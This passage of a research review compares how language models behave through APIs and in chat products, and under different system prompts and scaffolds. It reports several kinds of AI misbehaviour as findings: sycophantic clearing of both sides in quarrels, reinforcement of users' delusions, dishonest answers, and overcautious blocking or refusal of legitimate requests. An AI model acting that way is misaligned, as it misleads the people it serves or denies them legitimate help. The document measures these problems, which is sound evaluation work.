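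The 3.4-point gap comes from a regression on whether each answer was correct (1) or not (0). The regression has terms for the benchmark, the system, the individual question and whether the answer came through the API, and the API term is the gap. Wang and colleagues let the gap differ between benchmarks, which makes the average less certain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 5.6 points. When they kept the nine benchmarks fixed and resampled only the questions, they got 3.2 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 3.6. This narrower interval describes only these nine benchmarks, so the wider one is a better guide for generalising to others.

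AITA accounts for much of the average gap. Its gap was 11.9 points, and the next largest was 5.3, on WinoGrande. The other eight benchmarks average about 2.4. On most of the general-ability benchmarks, the models get nearly everything right, which leaves little room for a gap, but a small gap can still mean many more errors. On GSM8K, for example, the error rate was 1.3% through the API and 3.0% in the product.

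The products were also less consistent, with an average test-retest agreement of 94.8%, compared with 96.9% for the API. Test-retest agreement is the chance that two runs on the same question are both right or both wrong. If a system answers a question correctly in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs agree, so agreement on that question is 60%. Part of the gap in consistency follows from the gap in accuracy, since a system that is right 99% of the time will agree on nearly all pairs of runs.

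The largest drop in consistency was for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where agreement fell from 95.9% through the API to 77.5% in the product, and accuracy fell from 94.0% to 75.0%. The accuracy gap had a standard error of 4.9 points over five runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs. The product seems to have sometimes behaved very differently, rather than always being slightly worse.

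Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems through the API and in the chat product, then compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.52 over the benchmarks. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where they ran from about 92% to 96%. The MMLU set had 96 questions, so one question is worth about a percentage point, and two rounds of API tests would probably produce different rankings too. The 0.52 average is good evidence that small differences on a leaderboard don't carry over to the product, but large differences between systems mostly did.

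The paper also compares the gap with the effect of changing model version. Through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning switched off differed by 4.5 points on average, ignoring direction. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points lower in the product than through the API. The paper concludes that changing the surface can hurt as much as downgrading a full model version. The sizes are similar, but "downgrading" is the wrong word because the newer model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks.

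### Claude Haiku on AITA, and two GPT models on BBQ

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap in the study, scoring 72.6% on AITA through the API and 44.2% on Claude's website. This means it told both sides of the same quarrel that they were not at fault in about 27% of cases through the API and about 56% on the website. Testing only the API would have shown about half the website's rate of sycophancy.

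A model that blamed everybody would get an AITA score of 100%, so the result could mean that Haiku in the chat product was more eager to please or that it was more lenient with everyone. Either way, people who brought it a quarrel were more likely to be told that they had done nothing wrong.

On BBQ, the two GPT models ranked differently in the API and the chat product. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the product (90.8% to 93.9%). The set had 200 questions, so GPT 5.4 Thinking's API lead amounts to fewer than three questions and GPT 5.3 Instant's product lead to about six.

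A separate check makes this reversal look less certain. Because companies might treat accounts differently, Wang and colleagues ran GPT 5.3 Instant on BBQ from three accounts. The model scored 93.9% and 93.8% on two of them but 90.7% on the third, almost the same as GPT 5.4 Thinking. The differences between accounts were not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but a tester with only the third account would have seen no reversal.

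In the same check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 84% on BBQ from each of three accounts, but the study's main results list 93.1% for it in the product. That 9-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between API and product, and the paper does not explain it. Haiku scored 83% to 84% in the check, so Haiku may have been answering under Sonnet's name.

The researchers paired each entry in a product's menu with the closest API model, using company documentation, menu names and release announcements. A company may, however, serve a smaller or compressed version of a model in its app. This is only a guess, but outsiders cannot rule it out. If it is true, any gap between the API and chat results reflects two different models rather than one model in two settings.

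The main text says that every question began in a new chat, but an appendix says that the 200 BBQ questions shared a session. The difference probably mattered little, since a rerun with a new chat for each question gave nearly the same scores for Haiku and GPT 5.3 Instant.

### Trying to make the API behave like the product

Wang and colleagues tested whether copying the product's settings would close the gap, which would make API tests a good substitute for product tests. They first added texts circulated as the products' system prompts to the start of API requests for five of the seven systems. Consistency fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, closer to the product's 94.8%. The mean absolute gap in accuracy, which averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points without the prompts to 6.4 with them.

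The 6.5 doesn't match the study's other results. Averaging the published gaps for the same five systems and nine benchmarks gives 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. The paper gives no formula, but the researchers most likely averaged over individual questions. Suppose the API gets question A right and question B wrong, and the product does the reverse. Their benchmark scores are equal, so the gap between the scores is zero, but the gap on each question is 100 points. Averaging over questions gives a higher figure, which includes chance variation between runs. The reported standard error of 0.26 fits this explanation, because 45 gaps as scattered as these would give a standard error of about 0.7.

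On either calculation, the prompts failed to close the average gap, but they had large effects in opposite directions on individual models. For Gemini 3 Flash Fast, the mean gap fell from 4.6 points to 2.5. For GPT 5.3 Instant, it rose from 3.9 to 7.1, mostly because the prompt cut the model's HellaSwag score from 88.3% to 63.0%, while the product scored 91.3%.

The AITA scores show how much a prompt can do. Higher scores mean less sycophancy.

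| System | API without a system prompt | API with a circulated prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

With the system prompt, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored close to the product. Gemini overshot the product's score, Opus moved in the wrong direction, and Sonnet barely changed. A text that can lower a score by 30 points could clearly produce gaps as large as the ones in this study, so the experiment does not rule out the system prompt as the cause. The researchers warn that the circulated texts may have been wrong or out of date. Haiku, which had the largest gap, was not among the five systems.

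They then varied the sampling settings and reasoning effort of four models on BBQ and HellaSwag. Moving the temperature between 0 and 0.7, or top-p between 0.9 and 0.95, changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Changing the reasoning effort made a significant difference in one of eight tests, where GPT 5.4's score on HellaSwag varied by 2.2 points.

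This is decent evidence that sampling settings don't explain the accuracy gaps on those two benchmarks. But the gaps were small, averaging 2.4 points for these models, and the researchers didn't repeat the test on AITA or WinoGrande, which had the largest gaps. Whether a model reasons at all seems to matter more than how much it reasons. GPT 5.4 scored about 86% on HellaSwag with reasoning off and between 92% and 94% with it on, so a product that skipped reasoning on some requests would lose several points.

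### Taking the user's side

Klem and Peters (2026) tested the same behaviour as the AITA study at almost the same time, and called it moral sycophancy. Their paper, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek through their APIs and websites, using ten times as many pairs of posts as Wang and colleagues.

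They also measured three milder forms, using 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault: validating the writer's feelings or actions, softening criticism, and accepting the writer's account without challenge. They collected 57,000 replies in total. They sent each prompt to the website three times and to the API once at its default settings. For every model except ChatGPT, they also sent it to the API once at temperature 0.

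Testing four behaviours in four models gave 16 comparisons. The website was significantly more sycophantic than the API in 11, significantly less in 2, and not clearly different in 3. Setting the API's temperature to 0 instead of the default did not change any conclusion in the three models where this was possible.

DeepSeek showed the largest difference, and it went against the trend. It found neither side of a quarrel at fault in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43.0% on its website. Klem and Peters suggest that this may reflect the Chinese context in which DeepSeek was developed, where people may value consistent moral judgments because they support social harmony. But a shared culture can't explain why the API and the website differ, since the same company offers both.

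The results for the milder behaviours are less reliable because another model, GPT-4o, judged them. In a sample of 100 replies, GPT-4o found that 53% accepted the writer's account uncritically, while two human graders put the figure at 31% and 36%. If GPT-4o overcounts equally for the API and the chat product, the gap between them remains. But it might be responding to something that chat websites do more often, such as writing warmly, in which case part of the gap would come from GPT-4o's errors. Moral sycophancy doesn't have this problem, because measuring it only required comparing two verdicts.

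Three systems appear in both studies. The table gives the share of quarrels in which the model cleared both sides, so a lower share is better.

| System | Wang and colleagues, API | Wang and colleagues, product | Klem and Peters, API | Klem and Peters, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 29.4% | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 33.8% | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast mode | 14.2% | 33.2% | 11.1% | 20.9% |

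Both studies found Claude and Gemini more sycophantic in the chat product than through the API, but by different amounts. For GPT-5.3, Wang and colleagues found the product 3 points better, a difference that was not statistically significant, while Klem and Peters found it 24 points worse. Both teams collected their GPT-5.3 answers in May 2026 and used the same API model, gpt-5.3-chat-latest.

Chance can't explain a disagreement of 27 points, even with only 100 pairs in the smaller study. The difference might come from the wording of the request. Klem and Peters told the models to give only a verdict, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for the verdict in the first 150 characters of the reply. The type of account might matter too, since Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI had also replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model on 5 May, so both groups were selecting an older model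 from the menu. Klem and Peters had to change their software partway through to keep testing the right model.

### Conversations of twenty turns

In their study of delusional conversations, Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations, 14 with each model (GPT-4o and GPT-5) on each surface (the API and the chat product). Graders rated the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3. The score for a behaviour is the sum of these ratings per turn, averaged over the conversations. Four behaviours count as negative, including sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions, and four as positive, including pushing back and referring the user to outside help.

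GPT-4o scored 12.7 for negative behaviours through the API and 7.4 on the website. Its score for referring the user to help was 0.02 through the API and 0.81 on the website. The gap in reinforcing and escalating delusions was widest at the start of a conversation and had closed after about 15 turns, so a short test would have exaggerated it.

GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. It scored 1.95 for negative behaviours through the API, compared with 2.26 on the website, and 5.05 for positive behaviours through the API, compared with 3.22 on the website. The difference in negative behaviours is well within the margin of error, and the difference in positive behaviours is only suggestive with 14 conversations per surface. The evidence for the GPT-4o result is much stronger.

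The two human graders often disagreed. The correlation between their scores for individual turns was 0.41 across all behaviours. It was 0.09 for harmful advice and 0.68 for help referral, the behaviour on which GPT-4o differed most between the API and the chat product. The main findings did not change when GPT-5 did the grading instead of people.

Only the opening message of these conversations was identical on the API and the chat product. After that, the model playing the user responded to whatever ChatGPT had written, so a small difference in the first reply could grow over the next nineteen turns. Something similar happens to real users, but the final gap may therefore be much larger than the difference in any single reply.

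Kirgis and colleagues accessed OpenAI's models through the gateway OpenRouter, which may also have contributed. Another group, studying pseudo-science, stopped using OpenRouter after models' scores there differed by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale from their scores on the companies' own APIs.

### Changes between one test and the next

An audit compares the API and the chat product at one moment, and either can change afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues found such a change in the endpoint gpt-5-chat-latest. When Sam Paech ran his benchmark SpiralBench on it in August 2025, the endpoint showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In early October, on the same 14 opening prompts, the ratio had reversed. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations, so a change of grader can't explain the reversal.

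GPT-5's results changed far more over the two months than they differed between the API and the website. Different people ran the two rounds, so an unnoticed difference in method might explain the change, but this is unlikely because the GPT-4o endpoint gave roughly the same results in both rounds. The change may have been routine, since OpenAI's documentation says that the GPT-5 endpoint points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses.

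Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found the opposite pattern in Grok, whose ratings changed on the website but stayed the same through the API. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific argument that ethnic groups have shared genetic interests which migration threatens. Every model gave sensible ratings to two control statements, one well established and one long refuted, on both the website and the API.

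In late October 2025, Grok 4 on the website rated the pseudo-scientific statement from 10 to 92, averaging 33. About two weeks later, its ratings were all between 70 and 75. The API average was 24.8 both times. Scarso and colleagues attribute the change on the website to a silent update, and note that Elon Musk had reposted a claim about changes to Grok's system prompts on 7 November.

The website may instead have begun answering with Grok 4 Fast, a different model. When the researchers tested that model through the API later that month, it gave the statement exactly 70 every time. A new system prompt could also have had this effect, and the two changes would look the same to an outsider.

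By February 2026 the website had changed again. Grok 4.1 Fast still gave the statement an average of 75 through the API, but on the website it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs, and 40 and 42 in the other two. Three months earlier the API and the website had been 3 points apart. Scarso and colleagues read the zeros as a breakdown rather than a judgment, partly because Grok gave no reasons for them and partly because one reply answered 40 and then added 0. But the website still gave the well-established statement a high rating, and an instruction to reject claims of this kind would produce much the same result.

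The direction of the gap also varied among other models. GPT-4.1 rated the statement 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro rated it 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate it in all 15 web runs but rated it 25 in every API run. GPT-5.2 showed almost no gap.

All of these figures rest on one statement, so repeating the test shows how stable a model's answer is, but not how the model treats pseudo-science in general. The researchers also set the API's temperature to 0, which they couldn't do on the websites. That difference probably explains some of the wider spread of web answers, but it is unlikely to explain a shift of 20 points in the average.

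### Personal accounts and moderation

The audits so far used new accounts, or at least cleared the history, to keep a user's past chats from affecting the answers. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, kept the users' history. They gave 11 psychological questionnaires, in Russian, to 22 models through APIs. Separately, 15 volunteers filled in the questionnaires themselves and then had the chatbot they normally used do the same. Most used their chatbot every day, and the apps had memory functions.

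The study reports correlations between the chatbots' answers and those of their users. If this holds up, an audit with a blank account misses part of what a regular user gets. But the sample was small, with only 15 volunteers, who chose their own chatbots. The design also can't separate the effect of the product from the effect of the person. The API answers varied between runs, most of all on anxiety and depression, so a single questionnaire from someone's app could differ from the API result by chance.

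Klem and Peters cite a 2026 study by Friedemann Lipphardt and colleagues, which found that the websites for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated sensitive prompts, such as those about hate speech, more strongly than the APIs did. A product can therefore be stricter than its API about hate speech but more indulgent about a user's quarrels.

### Why no single correction factor works

Running every test through the API and then adjusting the scores would be convenient. The table shows some of the gaps between the API and the chat product, and lower numbers are better in every row.

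| Study | System | Behaviour | API | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Clears both sides of a quarrel | 27.4% | 55.8% |
| Klem and Peters | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Clears both sides of a quarrel | 82.3% | 43.0% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-4o | Negative behaviour per turn | 12.7 | 7.4 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-5 | Negative behaviour per turn | 1.95 | 2.26 |
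| Scarso and colleagues | GPT-4.1, November 2025 | Credibility given to pseudo-science | 34.7 | 12.6 |
| Scarso and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 | Credibility given to pseudo-science | 15.0 | 35.7 |

The simplest correction, subtracting the average gap of 3.4 points from every API benchmark score, can leave large errors or increase them. It would give 69.2% for Haiku on AITA, where the product scored 44.2%. For GPT 5.3 Instant on HellaSwag, the API score of 88.3% was already 3 points below the product's, and the correction would put it more than 6 points below.

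A separate correction for each system fails too, because Haiku's gap ranged from 1.7 points in the product's favour on WinoGrande to 28.4 points in the API's favour on AITA. A separate correction for each behaviour of each system also fails. Two careful studies in the same month found gaps with opposite signs for GPT-5.3's moral sycophancy, and a correction for Grok 4.1 Fast's view of pseudo-science that was right in November 2025 would have been wrong by more than 60 points the following February.

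A fixed ratio, like a fixed difference, can't convert API results into website results for every model and behavior. Klem and Peters report odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. ChatGPT accepted the writer's account in 62.8% of API replies and about 93% of website replies, so the odds rose from about 1.7 to about 12.7, a ratio of roughly 7.5. For DeepSeek's moral sycophancy, the ratio was 0.16.

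The gap between API and product scores should vary by product, behaviour and date if it combines the effects of several layers that each company sets for its own reasons and changes on its own schedule. For example, an instruction to be warm might raise sycophancy without affecting arithmetic. To convert an API score into a product score, a tester would need to measure the gap in the same product, for the same behaviour, at about the same time. This is still worthwhile when the API test is large, because sending a modest sample of similar prompts to both the API and the product can show roughly how far apart their scores are.

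### Which layer is responsible

A paired audit can show that the API and the chat product differ, and the evidence is strong for the largest gaps. Wang and colleagues synchronised their requests to the two surfaces, and Klem and Peters reached the same conclusion in 15 of 16 comparisons across three separate rounds on the websites. But neither method can identify which layer is responsible, because everything between the user and the model changes at once.

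The strongest evidence suggests that sampling settings matter little. They barely affected accuracy in one study and didn't change the conclusions about sycophancy in another. The evidence on system prompts is much weaker because nobody outside the companies could confirm that the circulated texts were real. The effects of the servers and the exact model version remain untested because outsiders can't see either.

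Results sometimes suggest a cause. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o's behavior on the website fell between that of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 endpoints, and it referred users to help much more often. OpenAI's router, which the company said might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5, would explain both findings. But a filter or an instruction about mental health could have the same effect, and the researchers could not switch the router off to check.

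Layers of the product may also interact. A system prompt might make a model more sycophantic only when it answers without reasoning. Then neither setting alone would reproduce the gap between API and chat results. Outsiders can test how much each setting the API exposes changes the results, but only the company can remove a single layer from the product and rerun the test.

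## Experiments that change the system prompt, the tools or the sampling settings

To find out what one layer does, a researcher has to keep the model fixed and change only that layer. Anyone with API access can do this for the settings a developer exposes, by asking the same model the same questions under two settings. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the setting is the cause. A paired audit can't support that conclusion, because it changes several layers at once. Hidden text that a developer adds to API requests is less of a problem here, since it is present under both settings and can't by itself produce a difference between them.

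The drawback of these experiments is that the researcher chooses the settings. A researcher who moves a score by 30 points with their own system prompt has learned what a system prompt can do to that model, but not how the Claude app's system prompt affects it. Changing exactly one thing is also difficult when that thing is a piece of text.

### Telling the model who the user is

Products can put facts about the user into the system prompt, such as stored preferences or an operator's description of its customers. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model responds differently when such a fact is in the system prompt than when the user mentions it. The study used one large and one small model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 50 descriptions of people covering ethnicity, politics, religion, union membership, health, sex and sexuality.

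In one condition, the system prompt identified the user as, for example, a Christian. In another, the system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant" and the user's message began with "I am a Christian". The model then wrote 200 words about another group. The researchers repeated this for every pairing of audience and described group, and a separate program scored each text for negative sentiment from 0 to 1. For each described group, they subtracted the lowest score for any audience from the highest, then averaged these ranges over the 50 groups. An average of 0 would mean that the scores did not vary with the audience.

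For five of the six models, the range was wider when the system prompt identified the user than when users introduced themselves. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.227 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.127 for GPT-4o and 0.062 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference (−0.003). When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who prop up an unequal status quo. When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model described centrists as lacking the courage to stand up for the nation. When the users introduced themselves, both got much the same neutral paragraph about the political middle ground.

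Neumann and colleagues attribute the gap to the position of the information, but the wording changed too. Their system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's version did not include this instruction. A model that writes like a socialist after reading that sentence may be following the instruction. Some models took on the identity themselves, opening with phrases like "As someone living with a chronic condition". A cleaner design would use the same wording in both places. The experiment is good evidence that one plausible line in a system prompt can slant what a model writes about other people, but weak evidence that the line's position is responsible.

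A second experiment has the same flaw. The models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as an organ transplant list, and the researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Four cases make six pairs. To calculate τ, subtract the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divide by six. In the transplant example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt said that the user was Black, and A, B, C, D when the user said so. One of the six pairs is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With the system prompt, the answer also imitated Black American speech, which again looks like a response to the instruction about identity.

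In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, the system prompt moved rankings further from the baseline than the user's statement did. When the prompts only hinted at the user's identity through tastes and habits, the user's version moved the rankings more in the larger models. The ranking results therefore support a weaker claim than the descriptions do, that the two versions produce different rankings but neither consistently distorts them more.

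### Telling an email agent to be careful

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) used a design that properly separates two settings. The model acted as an email assistant that decided, with nobody checking, whether to follow the links in a message or block it. The test set had 1,000 phishing emails, built around real malicious addresses, and 1,000 legitimate ones. Recall is the share of phishing emails the model blocks.

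Litvak tested two Gemini models with system prompts and user requests that were each either neutral or security-focused. The table shows the recall for each of the four combinations.

| System prompt | User's request | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 52.8% | 45.1% |
| Neutral | Security-minded | 67.4% | 71.1% |
| Security-minded | Neutral | 98.5% | 97.8% |
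| Security-minded | Security-minded | 85.7% | 93.1% |

The main effect of a setting is its effect averaged over both versions of the other setting. For Gemini 3 Flash, the security-minded system prompt added 45.7 points when the user's request was neutral and 18.3 when the request was also security-minded, so its main effect is 32.0 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it is 37.4. The main effects of the user's request are 0.9 and 10.6 points, and Litvak concludes that the system prompt matters far more.

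A security-minded request raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall by 14.6 points under a neutral system prompt but lowered it by 12.8 points under a security-minded one. The average of these two effects, the main effect, is only 0.9 points. The difference between them, the interaction, is −27.4 points, so the effect of each setting depends on the other. A tester who tried the request only on the bare API would have concluded that it helps, which would have been wrong for a product whose system prompt already asks for caution.

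Recall is also an incomplete measure, since a model that blocked every email would score 100%. The table doesn't include false alarms, but Litvak measured them in a larger experiment that tested eleven models with ten system prompts. On average, a prompt with minimal instructions let 43% of phishing through and blocked 23% of legitimate emails. A prompt that put security first let 7% of phishing through but blocked 57% of legitimate emails. Subtracting the false alarm rate from recall gives 34 points for the minimal prompt and 36 for the cautious one. The cautious prompt hardly improved the models' ability to tell phishing from legitimate email and mostly made them more likely to block any email. Some of the gain of 32 to 37 points on the Gemini models may also come from blocking more email overall.

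More specific instructions did better on the test set. Under the general prompts, GPT-4o mini had let through from under 1% to 97% of phishing emails, depending on the prompt. When told to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the links, it blocked 93.7% of phishing emails and only 3.8% of legitimate ones. But the two domains matched in 98.4% of the test set's legitimate emails, so the instruction suited the test unusually well. On 100 legitimate emails where they did not match, such as a colleague's link to a shared document, GPT-4o mini blocked 72%.

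The effect of the prompt also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recall fell from 96.9% under the general prompts to 90.2% under its best specific prompt, but its false alarm rate fell from 70.2% to 4.6%. Most email users would accept that trade, although Litvak presents such drops in recall as a paradox in which precise instructions make good detectors worse.

The Gemini figures should also be read with caution because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the text of the emails, so one of the two models in the four-way table was judging its own writing.

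### Developers' own comparisons

The most useful thing a developer could publish is the results of the same safety test run with and without its real product prompt. No outsider can run that comparison with confidence.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) comes close. The company ran its tests with the refusal policy in the system prompt and reports that the model answered 0.00 of harmful requests through the API (a rate, so fewer than 1 in 100). It adds that the policy made the model refuse far more and that the system prompt "sharply reduces rates of deception and political bias". But the card has no figures for the condition without the prompt. A reader can't tell whether the policy cut harmful answers from 5% or from 60%. The reported dishonesty rate on MASK is still 43%, so either the original rate was very high or the reduction was less sharp than it sounds.

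Losing the system prompt is a minor fault if the bare model already refuses nearly all harmful requests and the policy adds only a little. But if the bare model answers most of them, the product's safety depends on a few paragraphs of text that an employee can edit. The single figure of 0.00 does not distinguish between these cases. The one-line honesty instruction more than halved Grok 4 Fast's dishonest answers, which suggests that such text can have a large effect.

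The Grok 4 card compares the API and website versions on tests of dangerous knowledge, with safeguards removed. Four of these tests have scores for both versions, and on three the scores are within 3 points of each other. On the fourth, a set of virology questions, the website version scored 71% and the API version 60%. xAI doesn't explain the gap. This is a paired audit, and only xAI could have turned it into an experiment, by changing the API version's settings to match the website's one at a time until the score changed.

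### Wrapping the model in a scaffold

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, had six models answer the same questions both directly and inside three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. Gringras preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, so readers can see which results were predicted.

The direct condition was a single API call with the benchmark's instructions as the system prompt, so it was not quite the API default. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternated between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed the first one's answer for bias, error and danger, and the first could then revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into smaller ones, answered them in separate calls, and combined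 the answers in a final call.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ, also used in the study by Wang and colleagues, tests for social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The third tests whether a model agrees with the user's stated opinion. The fourth combines two sets of requests, most of them harmless but worded so that an overcautious model would refuse. An answer counts as safe if it is correct by its benchmark's standard. Across the four benchmarks combined, 75.9% of answers to direct calls were safe, compared with 75.1% in the ReAct scaffold, 75.0% in the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce.

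Gringras reports these differences in two forms borrowed from medical trials. The risk difference is one rate minus the other, so for map-reduce it is 68.6 − 75.9 = −7.3 points. The number needed to harm is 1 divided by the size of that difference as a proportion. For map-reduce this is 1/0.073, or about 14, so on average map-reduce gives one more unsafe answer than direct calls for every 14 questions. The number is 133 for ReAct and 119 for multi-agent. Doctors use it to weigh a drug's harm to some patients against its benefit to others, but it is less meaningful here. "Harm" may be a stereotyped guess, a wrong answer about a misconception or a refusal to help with something harmless, and the average depends on how many questions of each kind Gringras included. For map-reduce, the number is 5 on TruthfulQA alone, and it doesn't apply to the overcautiousness benchmark, where map-reduce improved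 the score.

The small effects of ReAct and multi-agent are statistically significant, but Gringras had decided in advance that a difference under 2 points would not matter in practice. The 90% confidence interval for ReAct, −1.19 to −0.30, is entirely within that margin. This is stronger evidence that the effect is too small to matter than a non-significant result would be, which could just mean that the sample was too small.

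Part of ReAct's effect may have come from a configuration error that limited all the scaffolded runs to 1,024 output tokens instead of the planned 2,048. The error seems to have affected Gemini 3 Pro most. About 11% of its final calls on BBQ under ReAct, made through the gateway OpenRouter, used 1,000 tokens or more, and an answer cut off before the model names its choice counts as wrong. Leaving Gemini out halved ReAct's effect to −0.4 points, which was no longer significant. Descriptions of tests seldom include output limits, but a limit that leaves plenty of room to answer a direct question can be too low for a scaffold that reasons at length first.

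Gringras also had to discard 2,000 answers on the sycophancy benchmark because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and the experiment was meant to keep the model fixed. The mistake was discovered because the records showed which model had answered, which chat websites don't provide.

Map-reduce did worse because most of the questions were multiple choice, and the step that splits up a question usually dropped the answer options. The smaller calls that followed were therefore answering a different question from the one on the test. Gringras logged the traffic inside the scaffold and found recognisable options in half of the 150 questions going into the split, but in at most 5 of the requests at any one position among the smaller calls.

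Gringras then put the options back into every smaller call for 100 questions from each of TruthfulQA and BBQ. The table shows the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

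The options account for about 90% of the loss for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to identifying a mechanism, but the restored version also added an instruction for the smaller calls to consider the options, so the wording changed slightly too.

People rarely send chatbots multiple-choice questions, so much of the 7.3 points would not carry over to a real product. But a scaffold can also lose details from real requests. If a user mentions an allergy in the first sentence and asks for a week of recipes, a scaffold that makes a separate call for each day needs to include the allergy in every call.

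On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but on the same questions Opus 4.6 got worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 got better by 18.8. Whether map-reduce makes models more sycophantic therefore depends on the model tested.

The multi-agent scaffold has a similar problem. Its average effect is only −0.8 points, but on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. On questions where the passage leaves the answer open, accuracy rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%. This is probably because a reviewer instructed to look for bias makes the model say "cannot be determined" even when the passage gives the answer.

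Gringras kept the number of calls the same and made the instructions to check for bias gradually more aggressive. Between the mildest and the most aggressive version, accuracy on 300 BBQ questions fell by 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2, 13.0 for GPT-5.2, 12.3 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. Gringras treats these results as descriptive because the planned statistical tests were not run, but the larger drops are unlikely to be chance. The text inside the scaffold matters at least as much as its architecture, so a report that describes the scaffold as "multi-agent" without giving its prompts omits what changed the scores.

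The paper also finds that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in scores and the scaffold 0.5%. Scaffolds may still matter despite their small share, because effects that raise one model's score and lower another's cancel out of it. The benchmark's share reflects the fact that some benchmarks are harder than others.

One setting can also disable another. When Gringras tried a further scaffold with GPT-5.2, the benchmark's restrictive system prompt suppressed the scaffold's functions in all ten cases. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote most of the code for the experiment and was also one of the models tested, which Gringras acknowledges as a conflict. Without Opus, the map-reduce effect shrinks to −5.6 points but remains.

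### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

The largest effect of a scaffold on a well-known score came in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model must work out the rules by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same set of games.

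The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, it can write notes and carry them through the game. With the Provider Adapter, it also gets back its earlier reasoning, in a form the tester can't read, and the software condenses long conversations so that earlier work is not lost. The adapter runs cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, on the cases Astra solved with both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast, possibly because without the adapter the model has to work out again what it had already understood.

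In July, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

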